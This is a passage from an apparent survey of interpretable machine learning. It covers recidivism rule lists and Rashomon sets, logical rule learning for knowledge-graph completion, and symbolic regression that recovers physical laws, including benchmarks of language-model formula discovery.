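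Until recently it was hard to list the members of such a set, because there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth four on just 20 yes-or-no features, and only a tiny fraction are good. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search with quick estimates. For each possible question at the top of a tree, the program quickly builds a decent tree beneath it and drops the question if the total penalty is over the limit. It occasionally misses a good tree but usually recovers almost the whole set, orders of magnitude faster than exact methods. *ArborEnum* (2026) removes the need to cut continuous variables into bands beforehand, and its experiments show that coarse bands can hide many good trees and some important variables. This is relevant to the Florida lists, which depend on hand-picked age bands.

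With the whole set available, a court could look for a model that meets a further requirement, such as ignoring sex. Ben's prediction would depend on which model the court chose. The list that uses only age and prior offences predicts no new charge for him, yet it is about as accurate as the list that predicts a new charge.

The same freedom makes decisions harder to justify. In seven of the ten test runs, CORELS's second rule covered ages 21–22, and in the other three it added a similar rule for ages 23–25. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences would therefore get a different prediction depending on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Both versions are readable, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

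Publishing the whole set can also expose the training data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing a few recorded facts per person can be enough to ruin a short rule list's accuracy, unless one outcome is much more common than the other. An institution with many good models could switch to another when this happens. But in the paper's experiments on the COMPAS data, the more varied the published trees were, the more accurately an attacker could reconstruct the training records, which are people's criminal histories.

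### Would richer data break the tie?

Perhaps all the methods tied because the data contain little that predicts reoffending. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that justice data do not yet support highly accurate predictions, and no model can distinguish people whose records are identical. If noise makes the Rashomon set large, a tie is least surprising where prediction is poor, and the methods may no longer tie on better data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that most real tabular datasets seem to allow many good models, but adds that it is easy to construct data that allow very few.

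Dressel and Farid also found, using the Florida data, that people with little or no expertise, recruited online, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and also when both had more risk factors. The study compared algorithms with people, not readable models with opaque ones, so it is only a reason for caution about generalising from one county.

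Evidence from other recidivism studies favours Rudin on the narrower question. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression and random forests performed similarly. A rule list can also handle some cases and pass the rest to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports high accuracy for such hybrids when the black box handles most cases, but then only a minority of people get a decision they can read.

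### Readable and still unfair

CORELS's lists made much the same errors by race as COMPAS. Both wrongly flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend more often than white defendants who did not, and both missed white defendants who reoffended more often than Black defendants who did. CORELS could have used race as a variable, but none of the optimal lists did. The gap came from age and criminal history, since Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Anyone can see how a three-rule list produces this gap, but people may still disagree about whether the list is fair.

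The word "reoffend" is also poorly grounded, because in these data it means a new charge. The data therefore miss undetected crimes and include charges against innocent people. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* uses convictions instead, on the grounds that arrest data commonly carry societal biases.

The objective also gives equal weight to a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no", though the first might keep a harmless person in jail and the second might release a dangerous one. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they leave out these harms.

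### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

Much of the case for readable models assumes that users will notice when one goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others only its output, and the model used either two variables or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

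In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-variable model did (p = 0.5). Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was on average more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median, gave the same result (p < 0.001).

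The harm did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The researchers suspected that displaying the weights had distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, those with the clear model again did worse on two such apartments, but there was no significant difference when people were warned that the combination of rooms was unusual. The harm therefore seems to depend on how and when people see the model, and asking for their own judgement first may prevent it.

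A model's size also affects how well people can use it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that its 1,000 participants made more mistakes in working through a model as the number of operations grew. This favours a three-rule list, which is about as small as a useful model can be. But the apartment experiments tested members of the public with a weighted sum, and a judge with a rule list might behave differently.

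The researchers gained the most from the clear model, because they could see its weight on bathrooms and work out from that which apartments it would get wrong.

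## Missing facts in knowledge graphs: learned logical rules against embeddings

The Florida rule lists used data about one defendant at a time. Many databases record how people, places, drugs or words relate to one another, so a useful rule has to link several of them. A knowledge graph stores such facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Bob, lives in, London). Even the largest graphs, which contain billions of triples, have missing facts. Link prediction is the task of filling them in, such as finding the object in (Einstein, born in, ?).

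### A rule from ten facts

Take an invented graph with ten facts:

- born in: (Mia, Lyon), (Tom, Lyon), (Eva, Turin), (Leo, Turin)
- city in: (Lyon, France), (Turin, Italy)
- citizen of: (Mia, France), (Eva, Italy), (Leo, France)
- married to: (Leo, Mia)

Tom's citizenship is missing. A program might fill the gap with this Horn clause, in which the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and":

citizen of(*X*, *Y*) ← born in(*X*, *A*), city in(*A*, *Y*)

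In words, a person born in a city of country *Y* is a citizen of *Y*. Four pairs meet the conditions: Mia and France, Tom and France, Eva and Italy, Leo and Italy. The graph contains the predicted citizenship for Mia and Eva, so the rule has a support of 2. Its confidence is the support divided by the number of pairs that meet the conditions, which is 2/4, or 50%.

This calculation counts Tom against the rule, although his citizenship is merely missing from the graph. An older rule learner, AMIE, uses a measure that leaves out anyone with no recorded citizenship, which raises the confidence to 2/3. Leo still counts against the rule because the measure treats a person's one recorded citizenship as their only one, which is wrong if Leo also holds an Italian passport.

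A rule can have high confidence even when few cases support it. The rule "people have the citizenship of the person they married" is right every time in this graph, but the graph contains only one case, Leo's.

### How AnyBURL learns and applies rules

Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe AnyBURL, a program that finds such rules by generalising from paths through the graph:

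1. Pick a known fact, such as (Mia, citizen of, France), and walk at random from one end of it. One possible walk goes from Mia to Lyon and on to France.
2. Write the walk as a rule about these individuals: Mia is a citizen of France if she was born in Lyon and Lyon is in France.
3. Replace names with variables. Replacing all three gives the birth rule above. A shorter walk that stops at Lyon gives "anyone born in Lyon is a citizen of France" and the much cruder "anyone with a recorded birthplace is a citizen of France".
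4. Estimate each rule's confidence by sampling cases that meet its conditions and checking how often the graph contains the conclusion.

The program repeats these steps until its time runs out, and uses reinforcement learning to spend more of that time on the kinds of path that have produced good rules.

Meilicke and colleagues give two reasons to keep the narrower rules, which may look redundant. First, a narrower rule can have higher confidence. In their invented example, the rule that people speak the official language of the country they live in has 80% confidence, while the rule that people who live in Germany speak German has 95%. Second, the rule about Germany works even when the graph does not record Germany's official language.

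AnyBURL requires different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. Consider the rule that *X* is married to *Y* if *X* and *B* have the same son and *B*'s spouse is *Y*. If *X* and *B* could be the same person, the rule would often predict that *X* is married to *Y* from that same fact. These predictions are always correct, so they would inflate the rule's confidence for the useful cases, in which *X* and *B* are different people.

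To find Tom's citizenship, AnyBURL applies all its rules about citizenship and gives each country the highest confidence among the rules that predict it. If one rule predicts France with 50% confidence and ten rules predict Italy with 40% each, AnyBURL ranks France first. Learned rules overlap, and "born in Turin" and "born in an Italian city" may be the same evidence twice, so taking the maximum avoids double counting. But it also ignores evidence that really is independent. If the ten rules for Italy were independent, they would make Italy almost certain (1 − 0.6¹⁰ is over 99%).

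### Scoring a fact with vectors

An embedding model has no rules. It gives every entity and every relation a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates a score for each possible triple. TransE, an influential model from 2013, uses the formula

score(*s*, *r*, *o*) = −‖**s** + **r** − **o**‖

where **s**, **r** and **o** are the vectors of the subject, relation and object, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A triple scores well if adding the relation to the subject leads close to the object. Suppose that Tom is (1, 2), "citizen of" is (3, 1), France is (4, 3.5) and Italy is (6, 3). Tom plus "citizen of" is (4, 3), which is 0.5 from France and 2 from Italy, so the model prefers France. Training moves the vectors until known facts score better than false ones made by swapping in another entity.

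Real models use much longer vectors, and later ones use other formulas. As with Ana's small network, a reader can check the arithmetic, but the coordinates have no labels. A rule with variables also applies to a person added to the graph later, whereas TransE has no vector for that person until somebody trains one.

### Scores on two benchmarks

Researchers usually test link prediction by hiding one end of a known triple and having the model rank the candidates. They remove other correct answers from the ranking so that these do not count as mistakes. The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a perfect model scores 1. For example, right answers at positions 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

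In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) ran AnyBURL for an hour on several benchmarks, including the two that researchers use most often to compare rules with embeddings.

| Benchmark | Subject matter | Relations | MRR | Right answer first | Right answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | People, places, films, organisations | 237 | 0.332 | 25% | 51% |
| WN18RR | English words and their meanings | 11 | 0.496 | 46% | 57% |

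RotatE, a well-known embedding model from 2019, had an MRR of 0.338 on FB15k-237 and 0.476 on WN18RR in its developers' tests, so rules and embeddings perform about equally well. In 2020, Meilicke and colleagues concluded that AnyBURL beat most embedding models. They developed AnyBURL, but they also cite an independent evaluation in which an earlier version matched the best models of the time. Small gaps in these scores are weak evidence, because Delvecchio and colleagues found that papers report substantially different WN18RR results for the same baseline models.

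Graph neural networks are stronger competitors. They pass information along the edges of the graph, so a candidate's score can depend on all the paths that connect it to the subject of the question. One of them, NBFNet, reached 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR in its developers' 2021 tests, a lead too large to dismiss as noise. Graph foundation models, such as ULTRA from 2023, learn from several graphs and then make predictions on a new one whose relations were absent from their training data. AnyBURL's rules name particular relations, so it has to learn new rules for each new graph.

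In October 2026 Eiter and colleagues still described embeddings as the most widespread approach and large language models as a more recent one. They tested only AnyBURL, so their results do not show how far it now trails the best networks. Rules and networks can also be combined. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (2023) takes the few AnyBURL rules with the highest confidence, builds a small graph from the places where they match, and passes it to a graph neural network.

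### Looking for new uses of old drugs

Hetionet is a knowledge graph that combines 29 public biomedical databases. Researchers can use such a graph to look for diseases that an existing drug might treat, by asking (drug, treats, ?). A hypothetical rule might propose that a drug treats a disease if the drug resembles another one that does. A pharmacologist could look up the other drug and judge whether the resemblance matters, but would find it much harder to judge a distance between vectors.

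Eiter and colleagues trained AnyBURL on more than 2.2 million Hetionet triples. It ranked the right answer first for 19% of the test questions and in the top ten for 45%. When the researchers kept only the 1% of rules with the most support, these figures rose to 24% and 52%, so many of the discarded rules probably made the rankings worse. However, the test had only 302 questions, and the top-ten gain amounts to 19 of them. The researchers call the Hetionet results exploratory and do not report separately on drug treatments.

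### Learning rules by gradient descent

AnyBURL finds its rules by search, while Neural LP and its successor DRUM learn theirs by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. In some other hybrids, people write the rules and a network supplies probabilities to them.

Both systems turn each relation into a matrix with one row and one column per entity, and a 1 wherever the graph contains the fact. Multiplying the "born in" matrix by the "city in" matrix gives the number of paths from each person through a city to each country. Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice of relation, so at each step the model uses a weighted mixture of all the matrices. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, write DRUM's calculation as

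scores = **v** · Σ_*i* Π_*j* (Σ_*k* *a_ijk* **M**_*k*)

Here **v** identifies the subject of the question, **M**_*k* is the matrix of relation *k*, and *a_ijk* is the weight on that relation at step *j* in submodel *i*. If a submodel puts a weight of 0.9 on "born in" at the first step and 0.8 on "city in" at the second, a program can extract the birth rule with a confidence of 0.72.

*DRUM* (2019) reports that Neural LP sometimes gives high confidence to a wrong rule because it shares a condition with a right one. In a test on family relations, one of Neural LP's top rules was that if *B* is *A*'s brother, then *B* is *A*'s son. DRUM reduces this problem by using several submodels. Annotators who did not know which system had produced each list of rules got further down DRUM's lists than Neural LP's before they found an error.

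*Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2023) warns that Neural LP and DRUM train only on true facts, which raises the risk of false positives. In drug repurposing, false positives could waste resources or even endanger health.

### Rules that do not match the model

The annotators judged whether DRUM's rules looked right, not whether the model used them. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik examined this second question for Neural LP in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*. They found that the extracted rules can fail to derive facts that the model predicts, and can derive facts that it does not.

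This happens because the models count paths. Wang and colleagues give an example in which each contact with a flu patient adds 1 to a person's score, and the model diagnoses flu above 1.5, so a diagnosis requires two contacts. The rule "a person who has had contact with a flu patient has flu" has a weight of 1. If the program extracts only rules with weights above 1.5, it leaves this one out, and no rule explains the model's diagnoses. Lowering the cut-off to 0.9 brings the rule in, but the rule also diagnoses people with a single contact.

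No set of ordinary rules can reproduce this model exactly. Suppose a rule derives Alice's flu from her contacts with Bob and Dana. Two variables in an ordinary rule can stand for the same person, so the rule would still apply if Bob and Dana were one person. But the model would then count only one contact and would not diagnose flu.

The mismatch is large in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmark datasets and set the cut-off so that the rules could never derive a fact that the model did not predict. On datasets drawn from FB15k-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions. On those drawn from WN18RR, they typically derived 5% to 30%. Wang and colleagues found that DRUM's rules derived less than 7% of its predictions on every benchmark they checked. Checking that the rules are sensible would therefore reveal little about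 most of the predictions.

To stop the model from counting, Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced the sums in Neural LP with maximums, so that only the strongest path matters. The extracted rules then match the model exactly, and its accuracy stayed about the same. A similar change lowered DRUM's scores more on some datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts found, fell from 75.6% to 61.8% on a dataset from WN18RR, but only from 56.7% to 55.0% on one from FB15k-237. The restricted DRUM also cannot express a rule with two separate links between the same pair, such as "born in *Y* and lives in *Y*".

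The other remedy is to use a richer kind of rule. Rules can count if they can require Bob and Dana to be different people, as AnyBURL's can. Wang and colleagues prove that such rules can match DRUM exactly, but extracting the full set takes too long to be practical. For one fixed dataset, their program took less than three minutes to produce rules that account for every prediction, though they concede that these rules have many conditions and may be hard to interpret. Extracting rules from newer models of this type is also difficult. *GLIDR* (2025) tried several methods on one such model, and none worked best in every case.

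### Six million rules

AnyBURL avoids the mismatch because its rules are the model, but figures from Eiter and colleagues imply that it has about six million rules for FB15k-237, or more than 20 for every fact in the training data. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design when symbols keep their intended meaning and the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity. By that standard, AnyBURL's relation names meet the first condition, but it has too many rules to meet the second.

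A user can still see the single rule that gave the top answer its score. Explaining why that answer beat the others is harder, because the user must check that no rule gave another answer a higher score. Hundreds of rules may apply to one question, and FB15k-237 has an average of about 26,000 rules per relation. The winning rule may also be a poor reason for the answer. AnyBURL learns some rules with no conditions, which propose the same answer whatever the subject. Such a rule is easy to read but shows only that the answer is common.

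On some graphs, a learned rule set can be cut to a readable length and keep most of its accuracy. For WN18RR, AnyBURL learned about 70,000 rules in an hour, with an MRR of 0.496. The 64 rules with the most support, which a person could read in an afternoon, still scored 0.418. Stopping the program once it had learned about 64 rules gave only 0.131, so finding a good short list still required a long search. The rules for FB15k-237 were harder to reduce. The 5,338 with the most support scored 0.200, or 0.258 when the researchers divided that number among the relations, and few people would read that many rules.

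Confidence was a poor way to choose which rules to keep. On FB15k-237, the most confident 1% of rules had an MRR of 0.106, against 0.295 for the 1% with the most support. AMIE's version of confidence had the same weakness. On WN18RR, the top 1% of rules by that measure usually ranked the right answer first when they could produce it, but they could do so for only 6% of the test questions.

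## Physical laws: turning data and trained networks into formulas

AnyBURL's rules link facts recorded in words. When the facts are measurements, the natural readable model is a formula. Johannes Kepler found in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Symbolic regression automates this kind of work by searching for a short formula that fits data. The search also chooses the formula's form, which the additive model for pneumonia fixed in advance, so variables can multiply or divide one another or appear in exponents.

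### How PySR breeds formulas

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. PySR treats each formula as a tree. The tree for 14.8 × *t* has a multiplication sign at the top, with the constant and the variable as its two branches, which makes three nodes. The search works roughly like selective breeding:

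1. Create 40 separate populations of 1,000 random three-node formulas, such as 3.2 + *x*.
2. Draw 12 formulas from one population and compare their errors on the data, with a penalty for lengths that are already common. The best one usually wins, but weaker ones get an occasional chance.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random. This mutation might alter a constant, swap + for ×, or add or delete part of the tree. About once in a hundred times, the program performs a crossover instead, in which two winners exchange branches. The new formula replaces the oldest in the population, not the worst, which helps to stop the population from settling on one form too early.
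4. After many rounds, simplify the formulas and fit their constants to the data with a standard optimiser.
5. Record the most accurate formula at each number of nodes, copy some good formulas into other populations, and return to step 2.

Simplification has to wait because a useless formula can be a step towards a useful one. The expression *x* × *x* − *x* × *x* is always zero, but a single mutation can turn it into *x* × *x* − *x* × *y*.

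The user receives a list with the best formula at each length, and still has to choose one. Suppose that somebody drops a stone down an airless shaft and measures how far it has fallen after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The invented results are 5.1, 19.3, 44.4 and 78.2 metres. The true law is 4.9*t*², and each measurement is off by 0.2 or 0.3 metres. A search might return this list:

| Formula | Nodes | Average error (metres) | Score |
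|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 24.55 | – |
| 14.8*t* | 3 | 9.75 | 0.46 |
| 4.89*t*² | 5 | 0.22 | 1.90 |
| *t*²(5.07 − 0.046*t*) | 9 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The score is the drop in the natural logarithm of the error since the previous formula, divided by the number of nodes added, a rule from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The third formula has by far the highest score. The fourth has the smallest error, but its four extra nodes reduce it very little, and the formula is wrong outside the measured range. It predicts that the stone falls 461 metres in 10 seconds, while the third formula predicts 489 and the true law gives 490. A reader might mistake the fourth formula's negative term for air resistance, but the shaft has no air, and the term only fits the measurement errors.

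The rule is reliable only when there are many more measurements than constants. A formula with four adjustable constants can pass through all four points exactly, and its score would then be infinite.

Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists originally found in data, such as Hubble's law and the ideal gas law. The data were noisy, and some came from the original publications. Each program had five attempts of up to an hour at each law. PySR found seven of the laws every time, which gave it 35 successes in 45 attempts. The runner-up, DSR, had 22. No program found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Two purely neural programs never succeeded, although one of them had trained on billions of synthetic formulas. Cranmer developed PySR and concedes that he was more likely to use a stable setting for it than for programs he knew less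 well. An attempt also counted as a success if the true law appeared anywhere on the final list, so the test did not measure whether a scientist would have picked it.

### From a network's messages to forces

This kind of search soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Cranmer and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and then look for formulas that describe its parts. Suppose a law has two unknown parts, with a billion candidate formulas for each. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but fitting each part of a trained network separately means considering only two billion formulas.

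They used a graph neural network whose nodes are particles. For every pair of particles, one small network computes a message, which is a list of numbers. A second network adds up the messages that reach a particle and outputs its acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages. But if each message has 100 numbers, or channels, the network can spread the force across them in a way that nobody can read.

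The remedy is to allow few channels. Cranmer and colleagues either cut the number to match the dimensions of space or kept 100 and added a penalty that pushes unneeded channels towards zero. They then checked how well the true force, which they knew because they had simulated the particles, accounted for the most active channels. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. These are the results in three dimensions:

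| Simulated force | 100 free channels | 3 channels | 100 channels with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Falls with distance (1/*r*) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Falls with squared distance (1/*r*²) | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

In most tests the network with the penalty made the best predictions, but for electric charges its messages had almost no linear relation to the force. A researcher studying an unknown force could not check for this relation, and so would not know which kind of training had worked.

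In the second stage, a symbolic regression program fitted a formula to one channel at a time. For the 1/*r*² force it returned

message ≈ (0.021Δ*x* − 0.077Δ*y*) × *m*₂ / *r*³

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the offsets between the two particles, *r* is their distance and *m*₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force. This is the right form, because Δ*x*/*r*³ shrinks with the square of the distance. The two constants mean little by themselves, since the network can mix the directions of space in any proportions. The method also recovered a force that switches off at short range, but it did not succeed every time, especially when training had failed to produce compact messages.

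Other researchers copy a whole network into a decision tree or try to read an algorithm from its weights. The formulas here are more than a surrogate for the network, because Cranmer and colleagues replaced the network with them and refitted their constants to the original data. The resulting formulas are therefore judged by how well they fit those data, regardless of how closely they match the network.

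### A new formula for dark matter

Nobody knew the right answer in the next test. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the halos nearby. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of its channels turned out to carry information, and the formulas they extracted can be written as

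density excess = *C*₁ + *e* / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*)

*e* = sum over neighbours of (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*)^*C*₇)

Here *M* is the halo's own mass, *M*ⱼ is the mass of a neighbour and *r* is the distance to it. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler, hand-designed formula that adds up all the mass within a fixed radius. Part of the gain may come from the new formula having seven adjustable constants rather than the old one's three, though overfitting is unlikely with so many halos.

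The researchers then hid the densest 20% of halos, repeated the procedure, and obtained a formula of the same form. On the training halos, the network was more accurate than the formula, with an error of 0.063 against 0.081. The formula was more accurate on the hidden halos, where its error rose only to 0.089 while the network's more than doubled to 0.142. These results come from a single simulation.

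### Gravitation from thirty years of orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to the solar system. The network learned from 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data did not include their masses. The network had one adjustable number for each body, and it divided the total force on the body by that number to get the body's acceleration.

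PySR then tried more than a hundred million formulas on 500 of the network's outputs. The best-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation:

**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

The formula had 13 nodes, and a longer one with 17 predicted the orbits no better. The network's learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network did. The worst mass estimates were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon. Newtonian physics predicts this, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity.

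Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network, which allows its adjustable numbers to represent masses. They also supplied the distance between bodies as a variable, and they say the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions. The position data came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates orbits from a model of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations. The data were therefore much cleaner than telescope readings and already contained the law, a difficulty that Lemos and colleagues do not discuss.

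### Why longer laws are harder to find

With *M* possible symbols, there are *M*^*L* strings of length *L*. Ten symbols give 100,000 strings of length 5 and ten trillion of length 13. Many strings are not valid formulas, but constants can take any value, so the number of candidates is infinite. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that no method can always find the best formula efficiently, unless a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved efficiently. The proof concerns the worst case, so a program may still find a particular law quickly.

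Noise makes even short laws hard to find. In Hubble's law, a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance. On the data from Hubble's 1929 paper, two of Cranmer's six programs got a constant wrong in every attempt. *InsightSR* (2026) reports recovering 95% of the Feynman equations, a standard set of 100 textbook laws, exactly. With noise at a level of 0.001, only 79% of its results passed a looser test of numerical accuracy.

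More computing power does not help identify the right formula when the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well, contains many different formulas. A court can choose among equally accurate rule lists, but a physicist who wants the law of gravity needs one particular formula.

### Language models that propose formulas

Scientists use prior knowledge to guide their search for a formula. *LLM-SR* (2024) draws on such knowledge through a language model trained on much of their writing. The model receives a description of the problem and writes a candidate formula as a short Python function, with gaps for the constants. An optimiser fits the constants to the data, and the program stores the better candidates in separate populations. It then puts some of them into the next prompt and asks for improvements. The system is neurosymbolic because a neural network proposes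 the formulas and the program selects among them by how well they fit the data.

A model can also cheat without intending to. If the variables are two masses, a distance and a force, it can recite Newton's law and ignore the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, found signs of this on the Feynman equations, where the error of a simple language-model search fell abruptly within the first few attempts. They built a benchmark of 239 problems to prevent it:

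- LSR-Transform has 111 problems that turn a known law around. Instead of asking for the force between two bodies, a problem of this kind could ask for their distance, given the force. The researchers dropped any problem that a language model could solve without data.
- LSR-Synth has 128 problems that add an invented term to familiar ones. In a chemical reaction, for example, the ordinary term −*kA*² might appear beside *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴), where *A* is a concentration.

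The main measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which the formula has the right form, whatever its constants. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the form was right, and it agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 sampled cases. LLM-SR had the best result on LSR-Transform, 31.5%. The paper also gives 28.1% for LSR-Synth, but that figure covers only the 25 materials science problems. LLM-SR's scores with the same language model average about 13.5% when each field is weighted by its number of problems.

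The highest LSR-Synth scores of 2026 are no better. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), from October, reports these results on 129 problems, with ranges that cover three language models:

| Method | Right form |
|---|---|
| PySR (no language model) | 5.2% |
| LaSR | 2.8–6.5% |
| LLM-SR | 4.7–5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 7.0–8.8% |
| HarnessSR | 10.3–12.7% |

In SR-Scientist, a language model analyses the data and tests equations over many steps. HarnessSR optimises the program around the language model, then freezes that program for the test. PySR used no scientific knowledge and did about as well as LLM-SR.

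LLM-SR's score fell from 13.5% to about 5% in later tests, but those tests used different language models and judges. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and the fall does not mean that LLM-SR got worse. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) has its judge vote ten times on each formula and sends any disagreement to people. LLM-SR scored about 4% under that procedure. The language models in the table have only 20 to 35 billion parameters. *SR-Scientist* (2025) obtained similar scores with open models of up to 480 billion, so size alone did not help much, but none of these tests used the strongest commercial models of 2026.

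Results look far better when researchers measure only how well formulas fit the data. InsightSR's formulas gave accurate numbers on 80% of the LSR-Transform problems, against a previous best of 50%. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests on materials science, LLM-SR's formulas fitted 88% of the problems but had the right form in only 20%. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) reports that a prepared bank of candidates fitted about 100 of the 129 problems to within 1%, while candidates from language models fitted 64 at most. Adding the language models' candidates to the bank did not improve the result, so a good fit on this benchmark is weak evidence of scientific insight.

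Language models may be more useful in a smaller role. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared using them to write formulas, to choose among formulas, and only to set up PySR's search, for example by selecting variables and operators. Using them only to set up the search gave the best balance of accuracy, simplicity, stability and cost. Most of the 81 test problems were Feynman equations, which the language models may have remembered, but the formulas were still selected by a numerical test.

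### What a formula adds

The dark-matter result shows one gain, better prediction outside the range of the data, which seems to depend on finding the right form. Shojaee and colleagues found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to predict better outside the range they had learned from. A formula with the wrong form does not bring this gain, as the stone's fourth formula shows.

Unlike the weights inside a neural network, the constants in a physical formula have units that can be checked. In 4.89*t*², the constant must be in metres per second squared, and a physicist will recognise it as half the acceleration due to gravity, which can be measured separately with a pendulum. The constant 0.046 in the longer formula would have to be in metres per second cubed, and it corresponds to no known physical quantity. Units can also rule out a candidate formula before it is compared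 with data, for example if it adds a mass to a distance.

A formula is also easier to refute. Newton's law predicts a definite orbit for Mercury, and in the nineteenth century astronomers found that the actual orbit drifts from it by about 43 arcseconds a century. Since the law has no spare parameters to adjust, they had to look for an unseen planet or a new theory, and general relativity eventually explained the drift. If they had used a neural network, they would probably have retrained it on the new observations and not discovered that Newton's theory was wrong.

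### Formulas that fit but explain nothing

One of the seven laws that PySR found every time was Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*n*

The distance is in multiples of the Earth's, and *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on, with the asteroid belt at 3. The formula is short and fits well. When astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, it was within about 2% of the predicted distance. But the formula puts Neptune at 38.8, and it is actually at about 30. No accepted theory explains why the distances should double, and *n* is only a planet's position in the order, not a physical quantity that could cause anything.

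Kepler's third law also began as a pattern in the planets' orbits. Newton later derived it from his law of gravitation, which also explains the Moon's orbit and the fall of a stone, but no comparable derivation exists for Bode's law. Symbolic regression cannot make this distinction because it scores formulas only on their fit to the data and their length.

The dark-matter formula is still only partly explained. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why heavier and nearer halos count for more, but they left the rest of its form for a later study. When they withheld the masses, the search produced a similar formula that used speeds instead. They suggest that speed stands in for mass, since a heavier halo pulls its neighbours in faster. The version with speeds was about as accurate as the formula designed by hand (0.120 against 0.121), but if that suggestion is right, it predicts density from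 an effect of mass, much as the readmission model predicted illness from prescriptions.

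## Probabilistic logic with neural inputs: DeepProbLog and protein design

Cranmer and colleagues used a neural network to find a formula and then discarded the network. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, instead keeps a neural network as part of the program. The network supplies basic facts, each with a probability, and human-written rules combine them.

DeepProbLog extends an older language, ProbLog, in which programmers attach probabilities to facts and add ordinary if-then rules. In a textbook example, the probability of a burglary is 0.1 and that of an earthquake is 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm. Mary has a 0.5 probability of hearing the alarm if it sounds, and she phones if she hears it. The probability that she phones is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

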